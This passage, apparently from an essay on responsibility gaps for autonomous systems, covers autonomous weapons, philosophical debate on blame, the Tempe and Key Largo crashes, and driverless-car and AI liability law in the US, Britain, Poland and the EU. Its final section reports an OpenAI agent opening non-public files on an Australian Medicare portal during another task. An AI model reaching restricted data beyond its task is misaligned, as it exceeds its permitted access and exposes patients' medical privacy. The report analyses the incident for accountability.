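The machine is the remaining candidate for blame, but punishing it makes sense only if it can suffer, and if its suffering would trouble people should it later prove innocent. Such a machine would be a person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to answer for what they do. He adds that an army owes its enemies, at a minimum, that somebody answers for killing them, out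 of respect for them, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument for an accountability gap depends on how much autonomy a machine has. He accepts that unpredictability alone creates no gap, and that the weapons of his time were like long-range artillery. The gap arises only when a machine chooses in some fuller sense, and he does not claim to know exactly where that point lies. A self-driving taxi that brakes too late or a facial recognition program that returns the wrong face probably falls short of it. The companies behind such systems can test them and estimate how often they fail, so they can foresee much of the risk.

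Sparrow also doubted that human approval would solve the problem. A fighter pilot may decide when to shoot, but software interprets the radar data and marks each aircraft on the screen as friend or enemy. If the mark is wrong, the pilot made the decision without any practical way to check the information behind it. The reported approvals of Lavender's targets raise the same difficulty, although the officers could apparently have taken more than 20 seconds.

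### Objections to the argument

Some philosophers reply that commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon cannot decide whom it will hit, but if people die when she launches it and would have lived if she had not, she controlled whether anyone was harmed. The same reasoning applies to a company that puts driverless cars on a city's streets. It does not apply to an officer who had no real choice, and it justifies blame for taking a risk better than blame for a particular death.

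Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. Some harms are blameless, and blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. If a well-tested car hits a child who runs out from behind a van, the collision may be a pure accident. But if the company skipped tests that would have revealed a problem with half-hidden pedestrians, its managers are to blame, even though none of them foresaw this child. For Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, the real problem is ensuring that autonomous machines pose only a morally acceptable level of risk.

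The philosopher Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also argues that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of this debate to an older dispute over whether people are responsible because they meet certain conditions, such as control, or because of the practice of blaming and praising them. On the second view, society can extend the practice to the makers of learning machines. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held that view and still believed in the gap.

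Blaming practices can be mistaken, however. Oimann and Tollon point out that small children would not become blameworthy if most people started to blame them. Nor does an employee become blameworthy when everyone blames her because she was sitting next to the machine.

Peter Königs instead accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about words, and it does not show what a victim still lacks after receiving a full explanation and fair compensation for an accident that nobody could have prevented.

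Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be glad to let a machine choose and be spared the guilt. The danger is that officials would also find this convenient when the choice was not tragic. A minister who cut the number of ventilators should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the software that rationed them.

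The first premise is hardest to reject when applied to punishment, because it is unfair to punish people for what they could not prevent. It is much less convincing when the issue is who should pay for a broken leg. Yeung (2018) makes this criticism in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, a draft study for the Council of Europe, arguing that the supposed gap comes from a theory of responsibility that focuses on the conduct of the person who acted and neglects the victim's interest in being safe.

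### Blame, explanation, public accountability and compensation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four gaps, which have different causes.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | No one involved could have predicted or prevented an avoidable crash on their own |
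| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain a decision to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because the software is opaque |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to the public | A government relies on a private company's system, which citizens cannot easily examine |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who can and want to do it | Engineers and managers consider only the technical benefits |

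Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat reduced compensation as a consequence of nobody being to blame, not as a separate gap, since victims are then less likely to be paid. But compensation deserves separate consideration because the law can provide it without blame. Matthias observed that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes.

A gap can also arise without machine learning. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a harm, so that none of them seems to have caused it. Michigan's MiDAS system followed fixed rules that officials could read, so people at the unemployment agency had both control and foresight. The gap in blame came from the law, because the last two supervisors in the lawsuit had legal immunity.

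Because the gaps have different causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a program that lists the factors behind a diagnosis helps the doctor explain it but does not determine who pays if it is wrong, while insurance compensates the patient but may leave her without an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on new software or new liability rules alone. They propose designing the technology together with the organisation around it, so that both respond to relevant human reasons and suit the abilities of the people who run them. This aim is sensible but much harder to turn into a legal test than a rule about who pays.

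Yeung describes four ways the law can assign responsibility for physical harm. It can require proof that somebody intended the harm or was otherwise culpable, or it can require only proof that somebody was careless. It can hold a person or company liable however careful they were (strict liability). It can also make people buy insurance that pays the victim. The first approach gives people the most freedom to act, and the last two give victims the most security. Yeung does not think any of them is right for every harm, so legislators have to choose.

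### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite failure is to blame somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the machinery had sent the signal to close the valve, but it led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. They then cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading panel.

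Whom people tend to blame changes as a system becomes more autonomous.

| What the system does | Whom people tend to blame | When this is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The person who decided | That person could not have checked the advice |
| Waits for approval | The person who approved | The employer allowed only seconds for each case |
| Acts while watched | The person watching | Nobody could have stayed alert or reacted in time |
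| Acts alone | The company or owner, or nobody | The law names an owner who cannot inspect or change the software |

The person closest to the harm sometimes deserves the blame. If the allegations against the Fargo detective are true, he had weeks to check where Angela Lipps had been and did not. But Facebook's moderators typically had only seconds for each item, so blaming one of them for a wrong decision would mostly protect the managers who set the pace.

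#### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. Vasquez was looking at her phone, on which she had been streaming a television programme.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (Altunyaldiz, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, notes that the car's emergency braking system was switched off. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one.

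The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also criticised Uber for inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its operators, and doing too little about the complacency that comes with watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator, Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had already settled privately with members of the family of the victim, Herzberg.

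Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. Five seconds is enough for an alert driver to brake, and she had chosen to look at her phone. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that research has long shown people do badly, and had switched off a system that might have helped when she failed. She received all of the criminal blame for an accident that she and Uber had both contributed to.

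#### Key Largo, 2019

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the system's speed control.

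A federal jury in Miami disagreed in August 2025 and found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Legal Reader, the verdict indicated that the design did not adequately account for distracted drivers and the road ahead. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to nearly $243 million. A federal judge upheld the award in February 2026. McGee, whom the jury found 67% responsible, had settled with the victims before the trial.

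More than four-fifths of the award was punitive damages, so the case assigned blame as well as compensation. In both crashes, the person at the wheel was attending to a phone while the automation failed to deal with something in the road. The outcomes differed partly because the Arizona prosecutor had to decide whether to charge each party with a crime, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the Florida jury could divide responsibility by percentage on a lower standard of proof. A civil trial is therefore better suited to harm that a person and a company cause together, but it can be slow and expensive. The Florida verdict came more than six years after the crash.

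### Who answers for a car with no driver

Self-driving cars can break traffic laws, most of which assume a human driver. Altunyaldiz warned in 2020 that criminal law was not designed for non-human actors, so perhaps no one would be liable if a car broke the law while its software was working as the manufacturer intended. American states have since tried several solutions.

According to Legal Reader, Florida treats the automated driving system as the car's operator while it is engaged. A computer cannot pay a fine or lose its job, so this rule alone leaves a victim with nobody to pursue. Florida also requires driverless cars to carry $1 million of liability insurance. The insurance covers the payment, but victims and insurers still have to work out who was at fault.

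A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. This suits a company like Waymo, which owns its fleet, controls its software and can pay for harm. But if families start to buy driverless cars, a literal reading of the law could hold them responsible when the software runs a red light, even though they can neither inspect nor change it.

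The most conspicuous gap was in California, where police in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and spoke to a company representative through the car's loudspeaker, but had no legal basis for issuing a ticket, according to the Polish news site Geekweek. Officers could ticket parked robotaxis by leaving the ticket on the windscreen. Waymo received more than 589 parking fines in California in 2024, worth about $65,000 in total, which is a small expense for a company of its size.

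Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for a driverless car. The notice reaches the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. Geekweek compares the system to pollution permits, because a company that accumulates too many violations can lose its permission to operate. This deters better than a fine because the department can review violations across the whole fleet and suspend the software that caused them. But it depends on officers seeing the violations and on the regulator being willing to act, as the department was when it barred Waymo from freeways.

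### Compensation in Britain, and the cost of a safety driver

Britain dealt with compensation before it had any driverless cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place in Great Britain. The victim does not have to prove anyone was careless, although the payment may fall if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This closes the compensation gap almost completely, because the insurer, a large company with lawyers, takes over the dispute about fault.

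The Act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in cars that run on software from the British company Wayve, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, argues that the safety driver's duty to supervise the car would appear to exclude the easier claim. A person sitting in the front with no such duty would not have this effect. No court seems to have decided the point.

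Suppose a self-driving car turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. If the car needed no human supervision, she would have to show only that it caused the crash. If it had a safety driver, she may have to prove that the driver had a reasonable chance to intervene and failed to take it. She may lose that argument if the driver had only one second to react. She could then claim that the software or the brakes were defective, but the companies hold the technical evidence she would need.

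Having a person supervise a self-driving vehicle is meant to protect cyclists, but it can make it harder for an injured cyclist to get compensation. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar problem because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Parliament could protect cyclists by making the insurer pay whenever the software was steering, whether or not a person was supervising it.

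The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. In June 2026 the UK government published a draft of the Act's safety principles, which would require such cars to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but it does not plan to have all the rules in place until late 2027. The law firm Anthony Gold expects that insurers, manufacturers and operators will have to give victims the vehicle's data early. That could matter as much as the liability rule, because a victim without the sensor recordings can prove little about what the car did.

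Poland, which has allowed road tests of automated cars since June 2026, chose a simpler rule. A licensed driver must sit in every test car, and the vehicle's holder is responsible for the damage, according to Geekweek. Responsibility may still shift to the manufacturer, the software supplier, or a driver who ignored a request to take over. The test organiser carries the insurance risk, so having a driver in the car should not prevent a victim from being compensated.

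### The European Union's liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that appear later if they still controlled the product, for instance through software updates.

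For injuries, these provisions largely close the gap Matthias described. He argued that programmers are not responsible for harmful behaviour a machine learns in use, but under the directive, such learning does not release the manufacturer from liability. The gap partly remains because a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defence.

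The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. As Bauer notes, they can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption. An injured cyclist therefore no longer needs to explain how a neural network works, though she still has to show that a defect was likely.

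The directive's main limitation for human rights is that it compensates people only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. Discrimination and privacy breaches alone do not give rise to a claim. Someone denied a loan or a job because of a biased score therefore generally cannot use the new rules, although someone injured by a driverless car can.

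In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped the second person. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer observes that no successor is planned. Someone who has suffered discrimination must now rely on national law or on the GDPR's right to compensation, which requires proof of a violation, of damage and of the link between them. Rights to an explanation, like those that borrowers now have, can help prove the violation.

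### Why a state cannot delegate its duties

A company's liability depends on the laws a parliament has passed, but a state's human rights duties come from treaties, and it cannot transfer them by contract. *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993) concerned a private school headmaster who had beaten a seven-year-old boy with a shoe. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies or individuals, though it found the beating too mild to breach the Convention. In *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), the Court applied the same principle to a state that had left its primary schools to the Catholic Church and had no effective way to detect sexual abuse of pupils.

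A ministry that hires a contractor keeps its human rights duties. If those duties passed to the contractor along with the work, a victim would lose her rights in practice, because she cannot take a contractor to the Strasbourg court. It is even less plausible that the duties could pass to a program, which has no money or legal standing. When software stops somebody's benefits, the benefits office is responsible, just as it would be if an employee had made the decision using a calculator.

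When the state's own decision violates someone's rights, the victim can be compensated even if nobody is to blame. Yeung points out that responsibility for violating a right is strict, so once a court establishes a violation, it need not ask whether anyone was at fault. For example, the police may lawfully arrest the wrong person if they had a reasonable suspicion, so an arrest based on a false face match does not always breach the right to liberty under Article 5. But if it does, the victim has an enforceable right to compensation, even if every officer relied on the software in good faith.

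The strict rule does not apply to most loans and taxi rides, because private companies provide them. Yeung concludes that states have to pass laws that allocate responsibility for the harms of these technologies, both before and after they happen, and that those who profit from the technologies should bear the consequences. Britain's 2018 Act is such a law, but the safety driver problem shows how a single definition can weaken it.

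### An AI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI and the Australian government both bear some responsibility, because the company's software entered a government system.

Blame is the hardest part of accountability to assign. Under Australia's Criminal Code, the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If an agent opens a file during another task and no employee told it to, there may be nobody who meets either condition. This is close to the gap that Matthias predicted. Still, a company that gives an agent tools and internet access has chosen to run a risk, which it can limit by restricting which sites the agent may reach and stopping it when it tries to go further. On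 Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view, any blame would lie with the people who decided on the restrictions.

Australia has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and requires an effective remedy for violations. The government owes reasonable security to people who trust a public insurer with their medical history, whether the intruder is a person or a program and whatever its intentions. But Australia has no national human rights act, so a patient cannot sue directly under the Covenant. She would have to use the country's privacy law and, if that failed, could complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose findings Australian courts cannot enforce.

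The contents of the files determine how serious such an incident is. Technical documents may contain nothing about any patient, while a single record of a psychiatric admission could lead to somebody losing a job, and no court can make an employer forget it. Australian law reflects this difference by requiring an organisation covered by the Privacy Act to notify the affected people and the privacy regulator of unauthorised access to personal information if serious harm is likely.

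An organisation that suspects a serious data breach generally has 30 days to assess it, starting when it becomes aware of the grounds for suspicion. When an AI agent is involved, the company that runs it may discover the breach from the agent's logs before the organisation that holds the files notices anything. If the company waited three months to tell the organisation, the 30 days would begin only then, and a patient might not hear about the breach until four months after it happened. A rule requiring companies to report an agent's intrusion to the system's owner immediately would close this gap without anyone having to settle who was to blame.
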